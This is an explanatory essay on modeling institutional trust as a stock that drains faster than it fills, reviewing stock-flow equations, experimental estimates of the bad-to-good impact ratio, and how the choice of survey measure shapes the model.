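# Modeling trust in institutions as a stock that is lost faster than it is gained

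## Trust, stocks and the different meanings of asymmetry

Models of institutional trust simulate how far the public will rely on a government, court, company or agency, and how that willingness changes over the years. One family of these models treats trust as a stock, like water in a tank that fills at one rate and drains at another. The level at any moment depends on how much has flowed in and out. Modelers often add that trust drains faster than it fills. This statement combines several claims, so modelers need to define its terms, starting with "trust", before they can write it as an equation.

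### Trust and trustworthiness

In such a model, trust is a person's willingness to rely on an institution whose conduct they cannot fully check. Trustworthiness is how well the institution deserves that reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes the same distinction, treating trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. People can trust an institution more or less than it deserves. A food inspectorate can let its standards slip for years while shoppers keep relying on it, because nobody has fallen ill yet. A police force can reform and find that people in the neighborhood still won't call. A model with a single variable for both trust and trustworthiness cannot represent either case.

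The words "cannot fully check" also matter, because trusting means accepting some vulnerability. Beyond a certain point, monitoring replaces trust. For example, a depositor who could audit the bank every morning would not need to trust it.

Most philosophers would find this definition too thin, because they take trust to be reliance plus some extra factor, often a belief about the other party's motives. That factor explains why a friend can betray you but an alarm clock can only disappoint you. The thinner definition leaves motives out, which is defensible in a simulation that has to connect trust to things people do, such as paying, complying and turning up. But people mind being lied to partly because of what the lie reveals about motives, so a modeler who uses this definition may still have to represent motives in the equations.

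Trust in institutions also differs from generalized trust, which is trust in other people at large. *Americans' Trust in One Another* (Silver, Keeter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of American adults who said "most people can be trusted" fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, and was again 34% in 2023–24. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) compiles polls showing that trust in the federal government fell much further over roughly the same decades, from 53% in 1972 to 17% in 2019. The two kinds of trust are connected, since people who trust others are twice as likely to trust the federal government most of the time (22% against 11%). Yet researchers disagree on whether falling trust in institutions lowers trust in people or the other way round, and using one as a stand-in for the other in a model implicitly assumes an answer.

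### A stock and its flows

A stock is a quantity that accumulates over time and changes only through its flows. A flow is the rate at which a stock fills or drains. The standard picture, which Sterman, in *Stocks and Flows*, uses to teach the idea, is a bathtub with a tap and a drain. Put trust on a scale from 0 to 1 and suppose that an institution starts the year at 0.60, gains 0.02 during the year and loses 0.05:

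trust next year = trust now + gain − loss = 0.60 + 0.02 − 0.05 = 0.57

People often misjudge how a stock responds to its flows. *All models are wrong* (Sterman, 2002) reports that when MIT graduate students saw a graph of water flowing into and out of a tub and had to sketch the water level, only 36 percent got it right. Many drew a level that copied the shape of the flow. The same mistake is easy to make about trust. Suppose that in the second year the institution doubles its gain to 0.04 while the loss stays at 0.05. Its managers will point to the improvement, but trust will fall again, to 0.56, because the loss is still larger than the gain.

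The first year's figures do not determine what happens to trust in the long run. If the yearly gain stays at 0.02 and the loss at 0.05, trust reaches zero after twenty years and then turns negative, which makes no sense. So at least one flow has to depend on the level of the stock. If instead the institution loses one-twelfth of its remaining trust each year, the first year's loss is the same, since one-twelfth of 0.60 is 0.05. But the yearly loss shrinks as trust does, and trust levels off at 0.24, where the loss is 0.02 and matches the gain.

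The difference comes from a feedback loop, a chain of causes that returns to its starting point and reinforces or counteracts the first change. Here the loop counteracts the change, because less trust means a smaller loss, which slows the fall. Other loops could reinforce it. Algan, in *Trust and social capital*, notes that people who trust institutions are more likely to comply with laws, and that governments then find policies easier to carry out. If policies that work also raise trust, this forms a reinforcing loop, which can amplify either a rise or a fall in trust. Both kinds of loop can operate together. *Modeling trust dynamics in conversational AI* describes a simulation in which reinforcing feedback drives an early rise in users' trust, which then levels off.

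How quickly does a stock with a counteracting loop settle? Modelers answer with a time constant. In the simplest case, which Albin (1996), in *Generic Structures*, sets out for students, the flow equals the remaining gap divided by the time constant:

change in trust per year = (level it is moving toward − trust now) / time constant

In the example, the gap is 0.36 (from 0.60 down to 0.24) and the time constant is 12 years, so trust starts falling at 0.03 a year. At a constant rate, trust would reach 0.24 in 12 years, but the decline slows as the gap closes. After one time constant, a stock has closed about 63 percent of the gap, which puts trust near 0.37. By Albin's rule of thumb, the halving time is 0.7 times the time constant, so the remaining gap halves every eight years or a little more.

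### What treating trust as a stock assumes

Calling trust a stock is a claim about people that could be false. It assumes, among other things, that the level of trust persists until something changes it. Sterman's example is a traveler who has one bad experience with an airline and never flies with it again. Even if the airline improves, the traveler never finds out and so keeps the same low opinion. *Why Not Tit-for-Tat*, a system dynamics paper on cooperation in environmental governance, makes the same assumption by treating trust as an expectation of reliability that people form from past behavior.

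Some survey answers look much less like a slowly changing stock. In Bell's figures, 35% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans trusted the federal government in May 2024. By February 9, 2025, less than three weeks into a new Republican presidency, trust had fallen to 15% among Democrats and risen to 20% among Republicans. The government still had mostly the same agencies and employees. If these answers record a judgment of its conduct that built up slowly, it is hard to see why they would shift so quickly when the presidency changed parties. A modeler can reply that respondents were judging the president, or that the stock drains very fast, but either reply abandons part of the idea that the answers measure trust in the institution and that this trust changes slowly.

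Treating trust as a stock also means that it can change only through a flow. A cause cannot act directly on the level of trust, so the modeler has to say whether it acts on the gain or on the loss. Trust can still collapse suddenly, since a scandal can make the loss very large for a week. Joyce and Winch's *Building, and Losing, Consumer Trust* advises online retailers that a firm can manage trust only through its inflow and outflow. A public apology, for example, might stop the loss, so that trust stops falling and stays where it is, or it might add to the gain, so that trust can climb. The claim that apologies restore trust doesn't specify which of these happens.

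Finally, a single stock needs a single scale, which is a severe simplification. The OECD's recommended survey questions, as Algan describes them, ask people to rate parliament, the police and the civil service separately, each from 0 to 10. Somebody who trusts the police but despises parliament has no obvious place on one scale of trust in "institutions". The meaning of a value such as 0.60 is also ambiguous. It could mean that 60 people in 100 trust the institution, or that the average rating is 6 out of 10. A loss of 0.05 would mean that five fewer people in 100 trust the institution under the first reading, and that the average rating has fallen by half a point under the second.

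Averages can hide most of the changes in trust because gains and losses offset each other. Between May 2024 and September 2025, overall trust in the federal government fell only 5 points, from 22% to 17%, while it fell 26 points among Democrats and rose 15 among Republicans. Generalized trust shows a similar pattern. Silver and colleagues asked the same 4,000 or so Americans in 2020 and 2025 whether most people can be trusted, and found that 14% had gained trust and 11% had lost it. Polls of two different samples would have shown a rise of about 3 points and missed that a quarter of people had changed their minds. A modeler needs to measure gains and losses separately to estimate the rate of each.

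### Four ways for trust to be "lost faster than it is gained"

The proverb has at least four readings. People run them together constantly, and each needs its own equation.

On one reading, bad events weigh more. This is impact asymmetry: one bad event lowers trust more than one comparable good event raises it, the pattern for which researchers most often cite Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*. In an equation it appears as two unequal weights:

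change in trust = (small weight × good events) − (large weight × bad events)

It is hard to decide which good and bad acts are comparable. If an official steals a million dollars, it is not obvious what good deed would be equal in size, and an experimenter who picks a weak one will easily find an asymmetry.

Another possibility is that bad events weigh no more than good ones but people notice them more often. Newspapers report the train that crashed and pass over the thousands that arrived. The asymmetry then sits in the share of events that reach the public:

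change in trust = weight × (share noticed × good events − larger share noticed × bad events)

A record of trust over time may not show whether the public gives bad acts more weight or notices more of them, yet the two explanations can support opposite advice about transparency. Suppose an agency does ten good things and ten bad things in a year, and trust gains 0.02 and loses 0.06. The public may have noticed two of each, with a good act adding 0.01 and a bad act removing 0.03. Or it may have noticed two good acts and six bad ones, each changing trust by 0.01. If the agency then publishes everything it does and the public sees all twenty acts, trust falls by 0.20 a year in the first case and holds steady in the second, where gains and losses cancel.

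The proverb can also describe speed asymmetry, in which trust falls toward a lower level faster than it climbs back to a higher one. The modeler keeps the gap-closing equation but gives it two time constants, a short one for decline and a long one for recovery. With a decline constant of 2 years, trust heading from 0.60 to 0.40 reaches 0.47 after two years, while with a recovery constant of 10 years, trust heading back from 0.40 to 0.60 reaches only 0.44 in the same time.

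How fast trust falls or recovers depends on how often good and bad events occur, as well as on how much each event changes trust. Impact asymmetry therefore doesn't guarantee that trust falls faster than it recovers. Suppose each bad event lowers trust by 0.03 and each good event raises it by 0.01. A year with two bad events and three good ones lowers trust by 0.03, and a year with one bad event and six good ones raises it by 0.03. Decline and recovery are equally fast, even though bad events weigh three times as much. An experiment that compares reactions to good and bad news measures these weights, but it can't show how long recovery takes unless the experimenters also follow people through a recovery.

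The historical record also doesn't show that trust always falls faster than it rises. Trust in the American government fell 17 points in a little over two years during Watergate, from 53% in October 1972 to 36% in December 1974. In CBS/New York Times polls, it rose 24 points in nine months, from 31% in January 2001 to 55% that October, then fell to 38% by the following July. The 2001 rise came after the September 11 attacks, and it would be odd to read it as a reward for good conduct, so it doesn't refute the idea that *earned* trust grows slowly. But it shows that the survey measure can rise quickly, which a model can't reproduce if it only lets trust rise with a long time constant.

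The remaining meaning of asymmetry concerns how far trust recovers. Path dependence means that present trust depends on past violations as well as present conduct, so old violations can limit how far trust comes back. The clearest evidence is a laboratory study, *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006). Participants whose trust had been damaged by untrustworthy behavior recovered it after seeing a consistent run of trustworthy actions. When the same behavior was combined with deception, participants' trust never fully recovered, even after a promise, an apology and the same kind of consistent good conduct. The study covered dealings between individuals within a single laboratory session, so applying its result to governments over decades is a long step. The result also supports the proverb only in part, because trust was not especially fragile when there was no deception.

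One stock of trust cannot produce this pattern. In a model of that kind the present level and present conditions fix everything that follows, so two agencies that both stand at 0.40 today, and behave identically from now on, must have identical futures. If one climbs back to 0.60 and the other stops at 0.50 because it once lied, the model needs something else that differs between them. The usual remedy is a second stock, of remembered violations, which lowers the level that trust is moving toward:

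level trust moves toward = level that present conduct would earn − penalty for remembered violations

Ordinary memory delays a recovery, whereas the penalty cuts it short for as long as people remember.

In survey data, a slow recovery and an incomplete one can look the same for years. Eurofound's *Trust in Europe bounces back with economic recovery* found that trust in institutions had rebounded after the Great Recession, but that in several of the worst-hit countries trust in national institutions had not returned to its earlier level. Trust in those countries may have still been recovering, which would fit speed asymmetry, or it may have stopped recovering below its earlier level, which would fit path dependence. Living conditions and public services may also have remained worse than before, in which case trust was tracking performance and there is no asymmetry to explain.

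Gradual disempowerment is the prospect that people lose influence over their institutions step by step as AI systems take over the decisions. Researchers who model it want a trust variable because people's willingness to rely on an institution plausibly affects how much they hand over and whether they try to take it back. The kind of asymmetry they give that variable could determine whether an early failure halts the handover for a year or for a generation, or whether lost trust in human-run institutions speeds it up.

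## What the experiments on trust asymmetry measured

In most experiments on the proverb, psychologists give people good or bad news about a person, a power plant or a police force, and record how much their trust changes. The results therefore provide evidence about impact asymmetry but almost none about speed asymmetry.

### From traits to a nuclear plant

The research began with judgments about individuals. Rothbart and Park (1986) took 150 trait words, such as "honest", and asked people how many acts it would take to establish that someone had each trait, and how many to disconfirm it. People said that favorable traits took more acts to establish than unfavorable ones, and fewer to disconfirm. By their account, a reputation for honesty takes many honest acts to earn and only a few dishonest ones to lose. The study recorded what participants believed about how such judgments work, and did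 not measure changes in their trust in anyone.

Slovic applied the idea to an institution by asking 103 students to imagine 45 news events about a large nuclear power plant in their community. For each event, they said whether it would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, and by how much on a scale from 1 to 7. Bad news had the larger effect. 50.0 percent of the students chose 6 or 7 for news that people near the plant had worse health than average, but only 18.3 percent did for news that those people had better health than average. The good news with the largest effect was that a local board of citizens had the power to shut the plant down, and only 38.4 percent chose 6 or 7 for it.

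The weights in an equation should reflect the average change in trust, which the shares of extreme answers measure poorly. In *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, Eiser and White (2006) averaged all the students' original ratings, counting falls in trust as negative. The average was −4.73 for bad events and 3.07 for good ones, a ratio of about 1.5. Bad events still had the larger effect, but the asymmetry is much smaller than the health example suggests, where the shares of extreme answers differ by a factor of 2.7.

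Even the ratio of 1.5 partly reflects which events were on the list. There were 26 good events and 19 bad ones. Some form pairs, such as managers who live near the plant and managers who live far away. But the bad events also include falsified records, employees drunk on the job and an official who lied to the government, and none of the good events is as dramatic. Most people would expect several of the good events, such as a year without problems or the existence of an evacuation plan, of any nuclear plant. With a milder set of bad events, the same students might have produced a lower ratio.

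### Why bad news might weigh more

Slovic gave four reasons for the asymmetry:

- Bad events are easier to notice. An accident or a lie is a definite incident, whereas a day of safe operation hardly counts as an event at all.
- People give bad events more weight once they know about them.
- People find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news.
- Distrust sustains itself. People who distrust an institution avoid the contact that might change their minds, and they interpret new events in line with their suspicions.

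Two of these reasons can't explain the students' ratings. The students read every event on the list, so it didn't matter which ones they would have noticed in a newspaper, and they had no opportunity to avoid the plant. Both reasons may matter a great deal outside the laboratory, but the experiment doesn't test them. A separate experiment by Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2001), which Eiser and White describe, gives some support to the credibility explanation. Participants were more inclined to trust a message that a food coloring was harmful than one that it was safe.

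Psychologists usually attribute the extra weight of bad events to negativity bias, a general tendency to pay more attention to bad information and let it count for more. They have found this tendency in attention, learning and financial choices as well as in judgments of people. But someone without this bias could still react more strongly to bad news than to good, because bad conduct is often better evidence than good conduct.

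Suppose an observer thinks that an official is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. Honest officials file accurate records 99 percent of the time. Dishonest ones do so 80 percent of the time, since on most days they have nothing to gain from a false one. By the ordinary rules of probability, one accurate record should raise the observer's confidence in the official's honesty from 50 to 55 percent. One false record should lower it from 50 to about 5 percent, and about 14 accurate records would then be needed to bring it back to 50. Trust is therefore much easier to lose than to gain here, even though the observer weighs the evidence correctly.

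Yaniv and Kleinberger gave some participants accurate advice and others inaccurate advice, then gave both groups advice of the same average quality. The participants who had started with accurate advice reduced the advice's influence on their decisions more than the others increased it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* suggests a similar explanation for this result. People used to accurate advice expect every recommendation to be close to the truth, so a single bad one gives them reason to think again. A good recommendation changes little for people used to erratic advice, because they expect some of it to be right by chance.

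If a fixed bias produces the asymmetry, a modeler might be able to use the same ratio of loss rate to gain rate for every institution. If people are instead drawing reasonable inferences, the ratio depends on what they already expect, and it should differ between an institution with a long clean record and one that the public has seen fail many times.

### A large preregistered experiment

*Is Bad Always Stronger Than Good?* (Liang, 2026) gives the cleanest estimate of the ratio. Liang registered the hypotheses before collecting data, and the final sample was 1,973 people in mainland China. Some read a news story about a street seller of fried dough sticks who changed the frying oil every day to protect customers' health. Others read about a restaurant manager who broke food safety rules by using the same oil for a long time. A control group read no story. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point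 scale, whether most people in society can be trusted.

The bad story lowered trust by 0.43 standard deviations compared with the control group, and the good story raised it by 0.23, a ratio of about 1.9. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average.) The two stories are much better matched than the events on the nuclear list, because both concern one food seller and one safety practice. The asymmetry is statistically significant, but given the standard errors that Liang reports, the true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere between about 1.1 and 3.9.

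This experiment measured generalized trust, not trust in institutions. A story about a careless restaurant manager might lower trust in strangers but leave trust in food inspectors unchanged, or even raise it if the inspectors caught the manager. The sample was also young and well educated, with an average age of 29. Liang's result shows that the asymmetry isn't limited to nuclear power or to Western students, but it can't be used to set the weights in a model of trust in a government.

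### Prior attitudes

Slovic's students were judging an industry that many people already feared. Bad news may have moved them because it was bad (negativity bias) or because it agreed with what they already thought (confirmatory bias). Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, tried to separate these explanations by surveying 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, which the British public mostly opposed. Bad events again had more impact than good ones overall. But people with clear views, for or against, interpreted the events to fit those views, which suggests that confirmatory bias explains most of the pattern. Bad events still had more impact among people with intermediate attitudes, so they may have some negativity bias.

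Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, found much the same in two surveys about the nuclear power and food supply industries. People who initially distrusted an industry trusted it less than other people did after both good and bad news. In the nuclear survey, they also judged bad news more informative than good news.

In a more direct test, Eiser and White wrote six good events and six bad ones, and told participants that the events had happened either in the nuclear industry or in the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad events changed trust more than good ones for the nuclear industry, but the reverse was true for the pharmaceutical industry. Because the same events produced opposite results, the choice of events can't fully explain the asymmetry. The pattern was similar for food additives. Bad news about colorings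 had more effect than good news only among people who already had negative attitudes toward them, and good news about vitamins tended to have more effect than bad.

Responses to a real disaster point the same way. Eiser and two colleagues happened to survey people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident, and they contacted the same people again afterward. Opposition to nuclear power had grown only modestly, though it is hard to imagine worse news for the industry, and people's earlier attitudes still strongly predicted their later ones. The survey measured attitudes to the technology, not trust in its managers.

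If prior attitudes matter this much, the ratio depends on the level of trust. A trusted institution has some protection against scandal, while a distrusted one gets little credit for improving. A model with one fixed ratio leaves out this reinforcing feedback loop. The nuclear industry is also a poor source for a typical ratio, since public distrust probably pushed its ratio up.

Not every experiment supports confirmatory bias. Maliqi, Lalot and Quiamzade (2025), in *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*, showed 204 employees in Switzerland a staged job interview. The candidate, accused of sending a sensitive email to a whole department, either apologized or denied responsibility. Participants then learned that she had helped keep a local volleyball club going. This good news helped her about equally in both cases, although the researchers had expected it to help more after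 an apology, which had left a better impression. The effect may have been similar because neither version left an impression bad enough for people to want to defend it.

### Policies, false alarms and cover-ups

The type of event also affects the ratio. Eiser and White sorted the 45 nuclear events into single incidents, such as an accident at another plant, and general policies, such as careful selection and training of employees. For single incidents, the average impact was 5.10 for bad news and 2.50 for good news, a ratio of 2.0. For policies, the averages were 4.35 and 3.64, a ratio of 1.2. They also ran a new study, with fewer than 40 participants, using events written for the comparison. The ratio was 1.9 for incidents and 1.0 for policies, so a good policy raised trust as much as a bad policy lowered it.

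A good policy may count for more than a single good act because it covers many future acts. The good event that had the strongest effect on Slovic's students, the citizen board, was also a policy. Poortinga and Pidgeon found that people particularly valued labels on genetically modified food, public consultation and making biotechnology companies liable for damage. Many of these measures let the public check an institution or hold it to account, so they may work partly by reducing how much trust people need, as well as by adding to the stock of trust.

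Some mistakes don't lower trust at all. Eiser and White sorted officials' judgments about danger into four categories borrowed from research on how people detect faint signals: a hit (warning of a real danger), a false alarm (warning when there is none), an all clear (correctly seeing no danger) and a miss (failing to see a real danger). Participants read about all four outcomes at a nuclear plant, once with managers who were open about what had happened and once with managers who were not.

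Overall, whether the managers had been right made no significant difference to trust, which changed by an average of −0.19 after correct judgments and −0.39 after incorrect ones. Caution mattered much more. Trust rose by an average of 0.37 when managers judged that there was a danger (hits and false alarms) and fell by about 0.96 when they judged that there was none (all clears and misses). (The paper prints −1.96, but its other averages imply −0.96.) Openness also mattered, with an average change of 0.22 when managers were open and −0.80 when they weren't. Trust rose more after an admitted false alarm than after an openly reported hit. It fell heavily only when managers missed a real danger and concealed it. An admitted miss did far less damage, even though the example was a toxic release that followed ignored signs of corrosion.

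This fits the laboratory result of Schweitzer and colleagues, in which trust recovered from bad behavior but not fully from bad behavior combined with deception. It suggests that a model should treat errors and cover-ups as separate causes of loss, because averaging them would misrepresent both. The finding about false alarms probably applies more narrowly. Participants judged one event at a time, and the public would presumably become less tolerant of an agency that raised false alarms every month. Eiser and White also doubt that people would be so forgiving if police shot an innocent suspect, which is another kind of false alarm.

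In a later study, when a doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe, trust in that doctor dropped considerably, and trust in doctors in general dropped by a smaller amount. A model with a separate stock for each institution may therefore need to let one institution's failure reduce the stocks of similar institutions.

### Competence and character

Tausch, Kenworthy and Hewstone (2007), in *The confirmability and disconfirmability of trait concepts revisited*, repeated the work on traits and found that the asymmetry was strong for traits of warmth and weak or absent for traits of competence. A plausible reason is that a dishonest person can easily behave honestly for a while, so honest acts prove little, whereas an incompetent surgeon can't perform a difficult operation well just by deciding to, so one success is good evidence of skill.

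Research on repairing trust, which Maliqi and colleagues summarize, also found a difference between failures of competence and failures of integrity. An apology restored trust better than a denial after a failure of competence, but worse after a failure of integrity. An apology for incompetence leaves open the chance of doing better next time, whereas an apology for dishonesty confirms people's worst suspicion.

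Other researchers divide trust in a similar way but reach the opposite conclusion, so a modeler can't simply give failures of character a high ratio and failures of competence a low one. *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* (2013), a critical review, describes the view of Earle, Cvetkovich and Siegrist that trust based on shared values is resilient and responds about equally to good and bad news. They consider confidence, which rests on how well an institution performs against objective standards, to be fragile. In their view, Slovic and many later researchers were studying confidence and calling it trust.

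Evidence from policing favors this second view. Oliveira (2020), in *Are trustworthiness and legitimacy “hard to win, easy to lose”?*, used a survey that questioned a representative sample of Australian adults twice and asked about any contact with the police in between. Bad encounters were more strongly associated than good ones with changes in trust in police *effectiveness*, which is close to competence. For trust in police fairness, which is closer to character, the associations were about equally strong. For people's sense of duty to obey the police, good encounters had the stronger association. The study was observational, and people who report a bad encounter may differ from other people in ways that also affect their trust. But its great advantage over the trait studies is that it concerns a real institution. The evidence doesn't yet justify giving competence and character different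 ratios.

### Encounters instead of headlines

In *Vulnerability or resilience?*, Zhu, Yao and Jiang (2023) tried to get closer to real experience than imaginary headlines by having Chinese students play a game for money. Each student's anonymous partner was in fact a computer program. The student could take a safe 10 yuan or rely on the partner to divide a larger sum. A fair partner would give the student 15 yuan, and a selfish one 8. After learning what the partner had chosen, the students decided again. Their willingness to take the risk, on a nine-point scale, fell by an average of 1.32 points after a selfish choice and rose by 0.40 after a fair one.

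That is a ratio of 3.3, the highest in this group of studies, but the estimate is uncertain. Each group had only about 35 students, their reactions varied widely, and the difference only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.050). The players also started at about 5.9 on the scale, which left them more room to fall than to rise. The experiment does show fairly well that the partner's selfishness mattered, not just the loss of money. When players believed that a random draw had decided the division, the same bad outcome didn't make them more cautious.

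In a second study, Zhu and colleagues gave other students descriptions of good or bad outcomes instead of letting them experience any. Good and bad information had about equal effects. This result fits poorly with the nuclear and food studies, which also rely on descriptions but found an asymmetry.

Maguire, Lowrey and Johnson (2016), in *Evaluating the relative impact of positive and negative encounters with police*, randomly assigned participants to watch a video of a staged traffic stop in which the officer treated the driver respectfully, disrespectfully or neutrally. Disrespectful treatment lowered participants' trust in the police somewhat more than respectful treatment raised it. Both effects were much weaker for views of the police in general, which matter for a model of trust in an institution, than for judgments of that particular stop.

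Only one of these experiments combined real contact with a later follow-up. In *A field experiment on community policing and police legitimacy* (Peyton, Sierra-Arévalo and Rand, 2019), police officers in New Haven, Connecticut, made unannounced friendly visits of about ten minutes to randomly chosen homes. The researchers measured attitudes through online surveys that didn't mention the visits. Three days after the visits, attitudes to the police were about 7 points higher on a 100-point scale among people who had received one, and a clear effect remained after 21 days. Trust in the rest of local government hardly changed.

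The visits had the strongest effect on the people who had started with the most negative views of the police. If people simply rejected news that conflicted with their attitudes, the visits should have affected this group least. The studies of imaginary events may therefore understate how much a distrusted institution can gain from direct contact, perhaps because a headline is easier to dismiss than a polite officer at the door. The experiment did not assign anyone to a rude visit, so it provides no ratio of the effect of bad contact to that of good contact.

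### The measured ratios

Each number in the table below is the average fall in trust after bad news divided by the average rise after good news. A ratio above 1 means bad news had more impact. Where there are no suitable averages, the table gives only the direction of the result.

| Study | Design | Outcome | Ratio of bad to good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rothbart and Park | Judged number of acts needed to establish or disconfirm 150 traits | Traits of individuals | Favorable traits easier to lose; no change in trust measured |
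| Tausch and colleagues | Follow-up studies of traits | Warmth and competence of individuals | Well above 1 for warmth, closer to 1 for competence |
| Slovic, averages from Eiser and White | 103 students, 45 imagined events | Trust in nuclear plant managers | 1.5 overall; 2.0 for incidents, 1.2 for policies |
| Eiser and White, new events | Imagined incidents and policies | Trust in nuclear plant managers | 1.9 for incidents, 1.0 for policies |
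| Eiser and White, two industries | 12 imagined events | Trust in each industry | Above 1 for nuclear, below 1 for pharmaceuticals |
| Cvetkovich and colleagues | Two surveys with good and bad news | Trust in the nuclear and food industries | Varies with prior trust |
| Poortinga and Pidgeon | Survey of 396 people, imagined events | Trust concerning modified food | Above 1 overall and among the undecided |
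| Liang | Experiment, 1,973 people, news stories | Generalized trust | 1.9 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Money game with 286 students across two studies | Willingness to rely on a partner | 3.3 when experienced, about 1 when described |
| Maguire and colleagues | Experiment with videos of a traffic stop | Trust in police | Somewhat above 1 |
| Oliveira | Survey of the same people at two times | Attitudes to police after real contact | Above 1 for effectiveness, about 1 for fairness, below 1 for duty to obey |
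| Peyton and colleagues | Field experiment with police visits | Attitudes to police | None, as all contact was good |
| Maliqi and colleagues | Experiment with 204 employees | Trust in a job candidate | None, as all later news was good |

The ratios range from 1.0 to 3.3, and those for institutions go no higher than 2.0. Some modelers assume higher ratios. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025), for example, treats a threefold ratio as its empirical target, which is higher than any of the institutional averages here. The studies also measured such different things that an average of their ratios would mean very little.

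### What a modeler can take from them

For single events at an institution that people neither love nor hate, a modeler can reasonably start with a ratio of loss to gain between 1 and 2, then test how much the results depend on it, which may be a great deal. If the public notices two good events for every bad one, trust slowly rises with a ratio of 1.5 or 1.9 but falls with a ratio of 3.3. The 3.3 ratio comes from one small experiment with students, so a model that predicts collapse only at that ratio depends on that experiment.

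The reported ratios mostly compare immediate reactions, often to events that never happened. The students in Slovic's study predicted how their trust would change, and people may be poor judges of that. In *Trust and Risk Perception* (2021), a critical review of the wider field, Siegrist points out that most studies are surveys, which reveal little about causes. The randomized experiments by Liang and by Maguire and colleagues provide stronger evidence about causes, though they too used stories and videos.

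The sizes of the reactions are even less useful than the ratios. If the standard deviation on Liang's seven-point scale is 1.5 points, a quarter of the scale's range, one story about old frying oil lowers trust by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every such story lowered trust permanently by that amount, six would take it from 0.60 to below zero. People read that many unpleasant stories in an ordinary month, and their trust in others doesn't disappear. So most of the effect must fade, or later stories must have less effect than the first.

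The ratio of trust lost to trust gained can change if the two effects fade at different speeds. When an effect fades at a rate proportional to what is left of it, its total over time equals its initial size multiplied by its time constant. Suppose a bad story lowers trust by 0.11 with a time constant of 10 days, and a good story raises it by 0.06 with a time constant of 20 days. The bad story has nearly twice the immediate effect, but the good story has slightly more effect in total (1.2 against 1.1, in units of trust multiplied by days). If the bad story's effect lasted longer than the good story's, the total asymmetry would be larger than the immediate one. Peyton and colleagues show that the benefit of one good contact can last at least three weeks, but their study has no bad contact for comparison.

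For the same reason, none of these experiments provides a time constant for recovery. To estimate one, researchers would have to damage people's trust in an institution, let its conduct improve, and keep measuring trust for months or years. They can't easily do that to a government or a court, so modelers have to estimate the speed of recovery from decades of public surveys that use the same question.

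## Choosing what the stock stands for and which survey measures it

Pollsters have repeated several questions about trust for decades, and a modeler who wants to know how fast trust recovers has to pick one. The questions concern different institutions and set different thresholds for what counts as trust. So the modeler first has to decide whose trust the stock represents, in which institution, and in what units. Each of these choices can determine whether trust appears to be rising or falling.

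### Whose trust, and in which institution

A national average may be far from most people's level of trust. Edelman's *Trust Amid Insularity* (2026), a survey of 28 countries by a communications firm, combines trust in business, government, the media and nongovernmental organizations into one index. The American average is 47%, but the index is 62% for the richest quarter of Americans and 33% for the poorest.

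The model's purpose should determine whose trust the stock represents. This should be taxpayers in a model of tax compliance, and the electorate in a model of whether voters will take powers back from an agency. For a reform of one city's police, the relevant people may all live in a few neighborhoods, where a national survey will have reached only a handful of respondents.

Choosing the institution matters at least as much. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026) reports that 61% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military, compared with 9% for Congress. Trust in the various institutions also doesn't rise and fall together, and this, rather than the difference in levels, rules out a single stock of "trust in institutions."

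The best evidence on this comes from political scientists who pooled 3,377 national surveys from 50 research projects, covering 5.3 million respondents in 143 countries between 1958 and 2019. Because the surveys used different answer scales, the researchers reduced every answer to trust or no trust. They then fitted a statistical model in which each country's underlying trust in each institution drifts from year to year. The model also allows for some questions consistently producing higher or lower figures than others, so where surveys overlap, the researchers can distinguish a real change in trust from a switch to a question that people tend to answer more favorably.

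Within countries, trust in parliament, government and political parties moved closely together, with correlations of at least 0.81. Changes in trust in the police were only weakly correlated with changes in the other three (0.11 to 0.17). The worldwide trends cover only the 89 countries that had been democracies for most of the period. By a simple straight-line estimate, trust fell between 1990 and 2019 by about 8 percentage points for parliaments and 7 for governments, and rose by 5 for the civil service and more than 12 for the police. Trust in parties also fell, while trust in the legal system showed no clear trend. Another method put the loss for parliaments at 18 points, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size. Trust in parliament rose in some countries, including Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and New Zealand.

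A single stock for all these bodies would average a loss of trust in some with a gain in others, and a modeler might conclude that little had happened. At a minimum, elected bodies and the agencies that carry out their decisions need separate stocks.

Gallup's *Global Confidence in Institutions* (2026) is a more recent check, based on surveys in more than 140 countries since 2006. Median confidence in courts, the military, elections and banks is higher than it was 20 years ago, and confidence in national governments is about the same. These findings count against any model in which trust in every institution declines over the decades. They don't contradict the pooled study, which starts its worldwide comparison earlier and leaves out countries that aren't democracies.

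### An average level or groups of people

Most modelers represent trust as a single number. *Do You Trust the Process?* (2025), which models whether communities accept policies chosen by machine learning, calls this standard practice but acknowledges that a formal definition may miss part of what trust means. A single number also hides disagreement. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust in government is 0.50 both in a country where everyone's trust is 0.50 and in one where half the people trust the government completely and half not at all. A scandal can lower everyone's trust in the first country, but only half the people's in the second, because the other half already have none.

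The alternative is to use several stocks, each containing people. Meylahn, De Turck and Mandjes (2024), in *Trust in society*, divide a population into trusters, skeptics and people who have lost all trust. They first called the last group doubters, and the published version, *Trust in society* (2025), calls them cynics. The flows are as follows:

change in trusters = newcomers + skeptics reassured − trusters unsettled − deaths

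change in skeptics = trusters unsettled − skeptics reassured − skeptics turned cynic − deaths

change in cynics = skeptics turned cynic − deaths

People change groups only by meeting someone from a neighboring group, so each flow between two groups is proportional to the product of their sizes. Trusters and cynics don't influence each other, because their views are too far apart. Cynics never regain trust. Newcomers all start as trusters, on the assumption that schools teach children to trust institutions.

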